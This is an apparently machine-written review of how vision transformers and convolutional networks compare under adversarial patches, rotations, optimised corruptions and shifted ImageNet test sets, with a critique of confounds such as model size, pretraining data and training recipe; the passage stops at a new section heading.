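# Vision transformers and convolutional networks under patch, spatial and corruption attacks

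## The two kinds of network, the attacks, and what else differs between the models

An image classifier takes a picture, scores each label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers mostly build and compare classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. For most of the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over the image. In 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, introduced a second kind, the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into squares and relates them to one another by self-attention, an operation borrowed from language processing.

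An attacker can make both vision transformers and convolutional networks misclassify an image by altering it. Most research on such attacks concerns changes too slight for people to notice. But an attacker can also paste a small, garish square patch into the image, rotate or warp it, or add fog, snow or a colour cast chosen to cause a mistake, and these changes can alter pixels by large amounts. Studies disagree about which kind of network copes better with these attacks, partly because the models they compare usually differ in many ways besides their use of convolution or attention.

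### How a ResNet turns pixels into a label

For the CNN, most comparisons use the ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of learned weights, usually 3×3. At each position the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, and the sums form a new grid, the feature map. Many filters run side by side, and each produces one slice, or channel, of the map. Because the weights are the same at every position, an object that moves a little to the right produces much the same responses a little further to the right, a property called translation equivariance. A filter may also move in steps of two positions (a stride of 2), which halves the width and height of the map.

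For a 224×224 image, the first layer of a ResNet applies 7×7 filters with stride 2 and produces a 112×112 grid. A pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, reduces it to 56×56. Four groups of layers follow, working on grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions a side. Each group consists of short blocks that compute y = F(x) + x, so a block's layers only have to learn F, a correction to the input x. He et al. found that this made very deep networks trainable, up to 152 layers on ImageNet. Finally, the network averages the 7×7 grid and converts the average into 1,000 scores.

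Each value in one of these grids depends on a square region of the image, called its receptive field. After the first layer, this region is 7 pixels wide. In the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, the layer sizes give a width of 11 pixels after pooling, 35 at the end of the first group and just under 100 at the end of the second. The receptive field becomes wider than the image only in the third group. Until then, changes an attacker makes in one corner have no effect on the values that describe the opposite corner.

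### How a vision transformer handles the same image

A ViT cuts an image of H×W pixels into N = HW/P² squares of side P. A 224×224 image cut into 16×16 squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. Each square is a token. A learned linear map turns its 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values into a vector, which is also 768 numbers long in ViT-Base. The network then adds a learned vector that marks the token's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. All 197 vectors pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in ViT-Base. Each layer consists of self-attention followed by a small two-layer network that processes every token separately. The network predicts the label from the final state of the class token.

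Self-attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who wrote it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into tables, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. For each query, the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values. ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, or heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. With 197 tokens, each head computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights per layer.

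The first of two consequences that matter for attacks is that a single self-attention layer connects all positions, whereas Vaswani and colleagues note that convolution needs a stack of layers to do so. A trained ViT uses this long-range connection. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance between tokens that exchange information and found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others stay local.

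The other consequence is that a single token can take nearly all of the attention weight, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose that, for some query, one token scores 8 and the remaining 196 score 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, that token receives 2,981/3,177, or 94%, of the weight, and the new vector is almost a copy of its value. An attacker who controls the pixels of one token could try to exploit this, though experiments are needed to show whether the attack succeeds in practice.

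Every layer of a CNN is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Apart from the initial cutting of the image into patches, a ViT has to learn the spatial relations between tokens from data, so it needs many training images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone were a few points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, but overtook them after pretraining (a first round of training on a larger dataset) on JFT-300M, an in-house Google set of some 300 million images. DeiT, from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), closed much of that gap without extra images. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base, but its training is adapted to scarcer data. Any difference in robustness between a ViT-Base and a DeiT-Base of the same token size and resolution therefore has to come from training.

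### Designs between the two

The first layer that reads pixels is called the stem. A ResNet's stem is a 7×7 filter with stride 2, followed by a pooling step. Its filters overlap, so most pixels contribute to several outputs. A ViT's stem is mathematically also a convolution, but its 16×16 filters move 16 pixels at a time, so they never overlap. Either stem works in either family, as *Robust Principles* (2023), a study of robust CNN design, notes, and the choice has some effect on robustness after adversarial training (training on attacked images).

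Several popular models combine more features of the two kinds of network. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses tokens of only 4×4 pixels, which gives a grid of 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens, and limits attention to windows of 7×7 tokens. The next layer shifts the windows by three tokens so that information can cross the old borders. Between stages the network merges each 2×2 group of tokens into one, so the grid shrinks from 56 to 28, 14 and 7 tokens a side, the same sizes as in a ResNet. The windows save computation by reducing the part that grows with the number of token pairs, in the first stage by a factor of 3,136/49 = 64, but they also prevent a token from attending to the whole image in one layer.

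*XCiT* (2021) introduced a transformer of the same name that keeps the tokens but computes attention between channels instead of between tokens. Small convolutions carry information between neighbouring tokens.

ConvNeXt is a pure CNN designed to resemble Swin. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step towards Swin without adding attention. They replaced the stem with non-overlapping 4×4 filters, enlarged the 3×3 filters to 7×7 and applied them to each channel separately. They also changed the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) from ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to the smoother GELU, and removed some normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. A result for "CNNs" that rests on ResNets alone may therefore depend on any of these details and have little to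 do with convolution.

### What the attacker is allowed to do

Nearly all the attacks in this field solve one problem. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse (often the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to y). The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)

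where S(x) is the set of allowed alterations of x. The attack families differ in S(x) and, as a result, in the method of search.

In an Lp-bounded attack, S(x) contains every x + δ for which the Lp norm of the change δ stays within a limit ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With colour values running from 0 to 1, Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, used limits of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step in a direction that increases the loss, and moves the result back within the limit if needed. The earlier fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step.

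For an adversarial patch the limit is on area. The attacker picks a small region, marked by a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and a filling δ with any colours at all:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

The gradient search is the same, but the colours can take any value a displayable image allows. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, for example, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) filled the region with random noise and then ran 10,000 steps of 2/255 each.

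The patch's position also matters. A 16×16 patch can cover exactly one of the 196 tokens, or be centred on one of the 169 points where four tokens meet and cover a quarter of each. Allowing every pixel position gives 209 × 209 = 43,681 choices, far too many to run a full optimisation at each, so patch attacks search for a position in quite different ways.

The attacked areas are small. One token covers 256 of the image's 50,176 pixels (0.51%), and four tokens cover 2.04%. Croce and Hein also tested a two-pixel-wide frame around the border, which covers 1,776 pixels (about 3.5%) and touches all 52 of the outermost tokens. They also tested a budget of 100 pixels scattered anywhere in the image (0.2%). This is called an "L0" attack in the literature, although the count of changed pixels is not strictly a norm.

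A spatial attack rotates an image x by an angle θ and shifts it u pixels horizontally and v pixels vertically, with θ, u and v kept within fixed ranges. Because there are only three numbers to choose, the attacker can try a grid of them. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues used 31 angles between −30° and 30° and nine shifts between −16 and 16 pixels in each direction, which makes 2,511 versions of each image. They counted the attack as successful if the classifier got any version wrong. Warping attacks instead move each part of the image by its own small displacement. No Lp limit describes the images these attacks allow well. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel changes every colour value by the maximum amount, but a person would hardly see the difference.

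An optimised corruption attack limits the settings φ of a function D that alters the image x. These settings might be the density and pattern of fog, the place and size of snowflakes, a colour curve, or the strength of chosen frequency bands. The attacker can use any image D(x; φ) with φ inside a given range. Fog can heavily alter all 50,176 pixels and still leave the attacker few settings to search. Drawing φ at random instead of searching for it gives an ordinary corruption, the kind that weather or a bad camera produces.

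Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with intermediate access can only submit images and read the scores; Croce and Hein's pixel attack used up to 50,000 such queries per image. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the alteration against one model and then uses it on another, which is the realistic case when the target is secret. A random perturbation involves no search. A white-box attack approximates the worst case within S(x), a random perturbation shows the average effect, and the result of a transfer attack depends on how similar the two models are. A family of models that does well on one of these three need not do well on the others.

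### Test sets that involve no attacker

Comparisons of the two families often report results on altered versions of ImageNet alongside the attacks:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of computed corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) at five levels of severity, 75 combinations in all.
- ImageNet-R contains artistic and other renditions of ImageNet classes, paintings and embroidery among them.
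- ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that a trained ResNet-50 got wrong.
- Stylized-ImageNet repaints ImageNet photographs in the styles of paintings, so that an object keeps its shape and loses its usual texture.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues warn that ImageNet-A may be harder for ResNets by design because its images were selected with a ResNet-50, so a ViT's lead on that set is weak evidence of greater robustness.

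### Two ways of counting failures

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Gu and colleagues report a fooling rate, Q/P, where P is the number of images that both models under comparison classify correctly before the attack, and Q is the number of those images that a given model gets wrong afterwards. A more robust model has a higher robust accuracy and a lower fooling rate.

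Robust accuracy and fooling rate can rank the same two models in opposite order. In an invented example with 1,000 test images, model A classifies 800 correctly before the attack and model B classifies 640, with 600 images in common. Under attack, A still classifies 330 of the 600 shared images correctly, along with 90 of the 200 that only it had right, so its robust accuracy is 420/1,000 = 42%. B still classifies 360 of the shared images and 15 of its other 40 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 37.5%. But B has the lower fooling rate, because it now misclassifies 240 of the 600 shared images (40%), while A misclassifies 270 (45%).

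Both numbers are valid. Robust accuracy is useful for choosing which model to deploy, since A does give more correct answers under attack. However, it also reflects A's higher accuracy without an attack. The fooling rate removes that advantage, but it depends on which models are compared. Adding a third, weaker model shrinks the shared pool of images towards the easy ones and changes every model's rate. When clean accuracies (accuracies on unaltered images) are close, the two measures mostly agree.

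### What else differs between the models

Gu and colleagues made a table of how four well-known models differ in their training. One of them, BiT, is a family of ResNets that Google researchers adapted for pretraining on large datasets.

| Model | Pretraining | Data augmentation | Input size | Weight standardisation | Group normalisation | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | no | 224 | no | no | yes |
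| BiT | yes | no | 480 | yes | yes | no |
| ViT | yes | no | 224/384 | no | no | no |
| DeiT | no | yes | 224/384 | no | no | no |

No two rows are the same, and ViT and DeiT, which share an architecture, differ in two columns. Some cells need correcting against the original papers. He and colleagues augmented their training images with random crops, mirror images and colour changes, so "no" for ResNet can only mean that they didn't use the heavier methods that came later. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) between 0.03 and 0.3, depending on the dataset, and left it out only in fine-tuning.

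Model size is the most obvious confound. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ResNets with 23 million to 965 million parameters and ViTs with 86, 307 and 632 million. A chart of all of them can lead readers to compare models that differ tenfold in size.

Pretraining data varies even more. The same study uses ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, ImageNet-21k, which is roughly ten times larger, and JFT-300M. ViTs gain more than ResNets from extra images, so the choice of dataset can decide which family has higher clean accuracy. It is worth checking whether it also decides which family is more robust.

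A model's training recipe, which is everything about training apart from the data and the architecture, is harder to infer from its name. He and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, which follows the gradient on small batches of images. Transformer recipes switched to AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and added longer schedules and many augmentations. Mixup blends two images, CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another, and Random Erasing overwrites a rectangle with meaningless values. CutMix and Random Erasing resemble harmless patch attacks, so training with them might make a model more resistant to pasted squares, whatever its architecture.

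The ConvNeXt study shows how much a training recipe can affect clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with the newer recipe, for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 90, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. The architectural changes that followed had added another 2.6 points by the time the network overtook the smallest Swin, so about half of the improvement by then came from training.

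Normalisation and activation functions are hard to place in this scheme because they belong to the architecture but are neither convolution nor attention, and designers move them freely between the families. They can affect robustness to patch attacks. Gu and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, and attacked it with a single patch. The fooling rate was 51.3% with weight standardisation, which rescales the filter weights, and 71.1% when they added group normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network in groups of channels. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.6% and 93.8%. BiT has both features and ViT has neither, so a patch comparison between the two models mixes the effect of these features with that of attention.

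A patch of fixed size covers less of the image at higher input resolution. A 16×16 patch covers 0.51% of the image at 224×224, 0.17% at 384×384 and 0.11% at BiT's 480×480. A ViT with 16-pixel tokens also has more tokens at higher resolution (576 at 384×384), so each token is a smaller part of what the attention layers average over. Gu and colleagues found that input size had only a minor effect on the fooling rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but those images were 32 to 64 pixels a side.

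The last confound is the attack itself. Any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better search might find failures that this one missed. If the search works better on one family than the other, the measured gap between them is partly due to the attack. Fu and colleagues' 2022 paper on the Patch-Fool attack reported robust accuracies against patches of 6.25% for the small DeiT and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Croce and Hein's greedier search over positions reduced these to 0.0% and 1.2%, leaving little of the CNN's apparent advantage, though the test images were different.

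Comparing models of similar size, trained on the same data with the same recipe, addresses most of these problems. Gu and colleagues built two matched pairs by training ResNets with DeiT's exact settings. In the larger pair, DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 79.85%, while ResNet-50 has 25 million and 78.79%. The smaller pair is less closely matched. DeiT-tiny has 5 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 72.18%, while ResNet-18 has 12 million and 69.39%. One weakness of matching is that a recipe developed for transformers may not be the best one for a CNN.

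## Comparing released models as they come

Testing models that other people have already trained avoids handicapping a CNN with a transformer's training recipe, because each model comes with the settings its developers chose for it. The method also takes little compute, and most early comparisons of the two families relied on it. Its weakness is that the researcher can't control size, training data or recipe, which all change along with the architecture.

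Six studies from 2021 and 2022 compared released models as they come. They offer little direct evidence on optimised patches, warps or weather. Only Bhojanapalli and colleagues looked for the worst change of that kind, by searching over rotations and shifts. The remaining evidence on changes outside the Lp limits comes mostly from random corruptions and altered test sets.

### Crossing model size with training data

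Bhojanapalli and colleagues collected five ResNets and five ViTs of widely differing sizes. The ResNets were BiT models. The ViTs came in three sizes, and the two smaller sizes each came with either 16-pixel or 32-pixel tokens. For both families they used versions pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) and JFT-300M (300 million). All the models then went through fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, on ImageNet.

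Both families include models pretrained at all three data sizes, so they can be compared at each size to see how the gap changes as the data grow. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all 75 corruptions, the ViTs pretrained on 1.3 million images were less accurate than ResNets of comparable size, and making the ViTs larger did not help. With ImageNet-21k, most ViTs were more accurate than the ResNets. With JFT-300M, the ViTs beat the ResNets on most corruptions and kept improving with more parameters or smaller tokens.

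Results on ImageNet-R followed much the same pattern, although its paintings and embroidery have little in common with computer-generated noise and blur. On ImageNet-A, the ViTs overtook the convolutional networks only when pretrained on JFT-300M.

The group then plotted error against number of parameters. Among models pretrained on JFT-300M, error fell steadily with size in both families but faster for the ViTs, so the gap widened. Among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the ViTs' robustness scaled no better than the ResNets'. In this study, then, the only support for the common claim that transformers gain more robustness from scale comes from models pretrained on JFT-300M, a private dataset.

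Models that did better on unaltered ImageNet also tended to do better on the altered versions. Some of the apparent robustness gap may therefore be a gap in accuracy on unaltered images, which is unsurprising because ViTs' accuracy depends so heavily on training data.

Among models trained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs did worse than the ResNets on corruptions but were more robust than ResNets of equivalent size to PGD, an Lp-bounded attack, with a limit of one grey level (1/255). The same weights can do better on one kind of robustness and worse on another, so these results may not carry over to patches or fog.

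### Early studies that credited the transformer

Four other early studies came to a simpler conclusion, that transformers are the more robust family. Paul and Chen (2022), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, based it on six altered versions of ImageNet. Lp-bounded attacks were the main evidence for Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, and for Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*. To such attacks Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, added a test on ImageNet-C. The models in these studies were matched to very different degrees:

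| Study | Data behind the plain ViTs | Data behind the CNNs | Parameters in millions, ViTs / CNNs | Tests outside the Lp limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Chen | ImageNet-21k | BiT: ImageNet-21k; ResNet-50: ImageNet only | 87–307 / 26–937 | corruptions, renditions, swapped backgrounds, random masking |
| Shao and colleagues | ImageNet-21k; DeiT: ImageNet only | ImageNet only, except two CNNs with 100 and 940 million images | 22–304 / 2–138 | none |
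| Aldahdooh and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet only | 49–304 / 23–138 | one random colour change |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet-21k; some ImageNet only | ImageNet only, or 940 million hashtagged images | 87–304 / 12–26 | ImageNet-C |

Paul and Chen came closest to a fair comparison, because their ViTs and BiTs had the same pretraining data. But the ViTs were trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), while the BiTs were trained with stochastic gradient descent and no dropout.

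Their main result on ImageNet-C is reported as mean corruption error, which averages a model's error over the 15 corruptions and five severities and divides by the error of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. Lower is better. ViT-L/16, with 305 million parameters, scored 45.45, and a BiT with 388 million scored 58.27. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone scored 76.7. The ViT did much better than BiT overall, but BiT did better at the highest severity of contrast change. The lowest error in the comparison, 28.3, came from an EfficientNet, which is a CNN, trained using Noisy Student Training with extra data and heavy augmentation.

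Paul and Chen attributed the transformers' lead partly to pretraining and partly to self-attention, but their own tables suggest that pretraining matters far more. They tested two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ mainly in pretraining data. The version pretrained on ImageNet alone scored 28.2% on ImageNet-R and 8.6% on ImageNet-A. The version pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 41.8% and 21.7%, more than 13 points higher on each.

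ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50 are similar in size, and when both were trained only on ImageNet, they scored 26.1% and 25.3% on ImageNet-R. The ViT did better on ImageNet-A, with 6.4% against 2.1%, but ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. An EfficientNetV2 with an added attention block beat the ViT-S/16 on both sets with 14 million parameters, against the ViT's 22 million. Paul and Chen took this as further support for attention, but acknowledged that the models in their table were trained differently, particularly in regularisation.

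One of their experiments resembles a patch attack without an attacker. They blanked out random squares covering between 5% and 50% of each image and measured accuracy on 1,000 photographs. With 5% masked, ViT-L/16 reached 82.3% and the BiT 76%. With 50% masked, they reached 60.4% and 52%. The ViT's lead therefore grew from 6.3 to 8.4 points, so only about two points of it came from the additional masking. Blank squares also only remove information, whereas an adversarial patch adds a strong false signal, so a network that copes well with masking can still cope badly with a patch attack.

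### Equal accuracy, unequal data

Benz and colleagues tested two models with nearly equal clean accuracy. ViT-B/16 scored 81.4% on ImageNet and 58.9% on ImageNet-C, while a ResNet-50 pretrained on the hashtagged images scored 81.2% and 52.0%. Clean accuracy can't explain the ViT's lead of about 7 points on corruptions, and the ResNet had seen far more images. But the ViT had more than three times as many parameters, and the two models were trained with different labels and recipes.

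Two other rows in the same table make attention a doubtful explanation. A plain ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet alone, scored 39.2% on ImageNet-C, so the hashtagged images raised the same CNN's score by 12.9 points, nearly twice the gap between the ViT and the better ResNet. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into tokens as a ViT does but mixes them with ordinary fully connected layers, so it has no attention and no sliding filters beyond the stem. Mixer-B/16 matched the plain ResNet-50 on clean images (76.5% against 76.1%) and beat it by 7.8 points on ImageNet-C. If a network without attention has as big an advantage as the ViT, then tokens, size or training recipe are at least as likely as attention to be responsible. Benz and colleagues wrote that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

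### A colour change and a stronger attack

The colour test by Aldahdooh and colleagues is the only one in these four studies that resembles the optimised colour attacks, and it involves no optimisation. Each new colour channel is a random mixture of the three old ones, for example

R′ = s · (αR + βG + γB)/3 + b

with weights α, β and γ between 0 and 1, a scale s of 2 and a brightness shift b of 30. They applied one fixed random draw to 1,000 images that every model classified correctly beforehand, so the result is a fooling rate.

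According to the abstract and conclusion, ViTs and their hybrids are more robust than CNNs. The hybrids, which are transformers with added components for picking up local detail, did have low rates, between 5.4% and 10.1%. But the plain ViTs had rates of 22.6%, 15.2% and 12.5% from smallest to largest, all higher than ResNet-50's 11.9%, even though they were larger and trained on extra data. ResNet-50 has 23 million parameters and had no pretraining beyond ImageNet. An older CNN, VGG16, had the highest rate, 32.6%. Rates varied more within each family than between the two.

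The fairest comparison in that table is between ResNet-50 and two hybrids of about the same size, also trained only on ImageNet. They had 10.1% and 8.1%. A difference of 1.8 points is 18 images out of 1,000, and the colour weights were drawn at random only once, so this is weak evidence either way.

Shao and colleagues ran only L∞ attacks and computed certified radii, the size of a change within which a classifier's answer provably stays the same, so their work does not bear directly on patches or weather. It does contain evidence for the transformer that does not depend on extra data. DeiT-S/16 and a ResNet-50 variant, with 22 and 25 million parameters, were both trained on ImageNet alone and had clean accuracies of 77.7% and 77.6%. Under PGD with the smallest limit tested, 0.001, accuracy was 48.9% for DeiT and 28.2% for the ResNet variant. The only remaining alternative explanation is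 the training recipe, and DeiT's used much heavier augmentation.

In the same study, a stronger attack reversed the ranking of two models. Swin-S kept 40.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.9% for the small ResNet-18. When Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that includes one without gradients, Swin-S fell to 7.9%, below ResNet-18's 14.3%. The plain ViTs fell much less than Swin-S, so an attack that looks adequate on one transformer can badly overstate the robustness of another.

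### Adding a modern CNN

All of these studies mostly used ResNets or older designs as their CNNs, although Shao and colleagues later included ConvNeXt. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared six BiTs and three ConvNeXts with two ViTs and two Swins. All 13 models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Pinto and colleagues kept each model's own training recipe because they believed that forcing a common recipe on both families damages one of them.

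They tested the models on shifted datasets, without attacking them, and looked for three kinds of shortcut that an attacker might exploit. The table shows nine of the 13 models. All figures except the parameter counts are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Background gap (lower is better) | Shape accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
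| BiT-R50x1 | 25 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 31.1 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 | 78.2 | 47.6 | 30.8 | 5.8 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 3.6 | 35.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 86.6 | 66.0 | 61.1 | 2.9 | 37.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0 | 43.2 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 30.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 47.1 | 4.0 | 47.2 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7 | 59.6 | 49.7 | 4.5 | 27.0 |
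| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 4.5 | 30.1 |

The background gap is the drop in a model's accuracy between two versions of ImageNet-9, a set of images with replaced backgrounds. In the first version, the new background comes from an image of the same class, and in the second, from an image of a random class. A larger gap means the model relies more on the background. The ConvNeXts had the smallest gaps. The ViTs and Swins had slightly smaller gaps than most of the BiTs, though BiT-R101x3, one of the larger BiTs, matched Swin-L.

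In the texture test, each image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, and the last column gives the share of images that the model labels by shape. ViT-L/16 does this far more often than any other model, while the other transformers do it no more often than the CNNs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran a similar test and found that ViTs with 32-pixel tokens went by shape more often than ViTs with 16-pixel tokens, even though the 16-pixel models had better clean accuracy. This would fit the low scores of the Swins, whose tokens are only 4 pixels wide, but their windowed attention could also be the reason.

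The third test was for simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the easiest clue and ignore harder ones that would work equally well. Pinto and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that a 0 always went with a car and a 1 always went with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the two classes apart, and after fine-tuning all 13 models had 100% accuracy. When the group swapped the photographs at random, 12 of the models still scored at least 99.6%. When it swapped the digits instead, those 12 dropped to between 48% and 49%, about chance, because they had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle.

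ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, at 95.7% and 52.8%. Attention maps for the smaller ViT-B/16 showed that it focused more on the digit in deeper layers. Evidently, a network that can attend to the whole image in one layer doesn't necessarily use all of it. This matters for patch attacks because an attacker would want to paste in this kind of small, simple, decisive feature, though the experiment didn't include any attacks.

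ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B, which has almost the same number of parameters, by about 3 points on each of the shifted datasets ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The larger models were closer, with ConvNeXt-L ahead by 0.3 points on ImageNet-R and Swin-L ahead by 1.3 on ImageNet-A. Swin-B and ViT-B/16, two transformers of the same size, differed by much more, 16.5 points on ImageNet-R. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, had no consistent winner either. ViTs had the lowest calibration error on ordinary ImageNet images, and Swin-L had the lowest on ImageNet-R.

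Pinto and colleagues also undermined one piece of the earlier evidence. Paul and Chen had reported that ViTs are better at recognising images that belong to none of the known classes, using the area under the precision-recall curve. That measure depends heavily on how many images come from known and unknown classes, and on which group counts as positive. In the usual setting, ViT-L/16 scores 64.6 and the smallest BiT 23.3. When Pinto and colleagues balanced the two groups, the same models scored 88.9 and 60.1. When they swapped the positive class without balancing the groups, the gap fell below 8 points. The area under the ROC curve isn't affected by either choice, and on that measure ViT-L/16 scored 90.6 and ConvNeXt-XL 90.0.

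They concluded that there is "no clear winner". They suggested that ConvNeXt may have caught up because it borrows components such as GELU from transformers, but called this speculation, since the models differ in too many ways to tell.

### One name, several models

Another problem is that a released model's name doesn't fully identify it. Five studies report clean accuracy for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet: 84.0% in Paul and Chen, 81.8% in Aldahdooh and colleagues, 81.4% in Benz and colleagues, 78.0% in Pinto and colleagues and 75.7% in Shao and colleagues. Differences in input size, image preparation and the version of the weights could each contribute to the spread. Paul and Chen copied their clean accuracies from the original papers, so their figure may belong to a higher-resolution version than the one they tested for robustness.

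A spread of eight points is larger than most of the gaps between families and can reverse a finding. In Paul and Chen's test on ImageNet-9, the background gap was 6.8 points for ViT-L/16 and 4.6 for BiT-R101x3, so the ViT relied more on the background (though they described it as the more robust of the two). In Pinto and colleagues' test, the gap was 4.5 points for the BiT and 4.0 for the ViT. The BiT's accuracies on the original images and on those with same-class backgrounds match to two decimal places in both papers, but the ViT's differ, so its weights or image preparation must have changed.

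The discrepancy is even larger on ImageNet-A. Paul and Chen reported 28.1% accuracy for ViT-L/16, 4.3 times that of the same BiT. Pinto and colleagues reported 47.1% for the ViT and 27.1% for the BiT, a ratio of 1.7.

### What a regression over released models can identify

With only a dozen models, one odd checkpoint can decide the result. Testing many more reduces that risk and helps separate the causes statistically. Pinto and colleagues cite one large benchmark of this kind, RobustART (Tang and colleagues, 2021), which covers architecture design and training techniques. They report that it found CNNs superior to transformers on naturally shifted datasets, the opposite of what the early studies concluded.

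The usual statistical tool would be a regression such as

accuracy = a + b·T + c·log(size) + d·log(images) + e·T·log(images) + noise

where T is 1 for a transformer and 0 for a CNN, size is the number of parameters and images is the number of pretraining images. The gap between the families is then b + e·log(images), so it is allowed to change with the data. The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues imply that it does change, from negative at 1.3 million images to positive at 300 million. A researcher who leaves out the last term gets one average gap, and whether it favours transformers depends on how many of the downloaded models had huge pretraining sets.

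Controlling for model size is difficult because size can be measured in different ways. Pinto and colleagues point out that ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters, 307 and 305 million, but need about 15 and 61 billion operations per image. Which CNNs each model is paired with therefore depends on whether the comparison controls for parameters or operations.

Whether transformers or CNNs score higher can depend on what the comparison controls for, as in the ImageNet-R results of Pinto and colleagues. Their four transformers averaged 57.1%, 5.6 points more than their nine CNNs (51.5%). Without the BiTs, only three ConvNeXts remain among the CNNs, and these averaged 64.3%, 7.2 points more than the transformers. A third method is to fit a straight line to the nine CNNs' ImageNet-R accuracy against their clean accuracy. The line rises 2.1 points on ImageNet-R for each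 point of clean accuracy, and the four transformers fall 1.0 point below it on average, with ViT-B/16 4.0 points below and ViT-L/16 0.9 above.

That last method has problems too. If an architecture improves clean accuracy and this improves accuracy on ImageNet-R, then holding clean accuracy fixed removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. All the BiTs have a clean accuracy below 79% and all the ConvNeXts are above 85%, so the slope of the line mostly reflects the difference between two research groups' models. The 13 models also come from only four families, and models within a family share most of their design and training choices, so the effective sample size is closer to four than to 13.

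A regression over released models can still estimate the effect of anything that varies within a family, such as size or pretraining data, provided the rest of the recipe stays roughly constant. It can also predict how well another released model of a familiar type is likely to do, which may be all that someone choosing a model to download needs to know.

A regression across released models can't separate the effect of attention from that of a training recipe that always accompanies it. If every BiT in the sample had one recipe and every ViT another, the coefficient b would measure the combined effect of architecture and recipe, and adding 100 more BiTs and ViTs would only make that combined estimate more precise. Separating the two effects requires training a CNN and a transformer in the same way, or one architecture in several ways.

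## Training both kinds of network the same way

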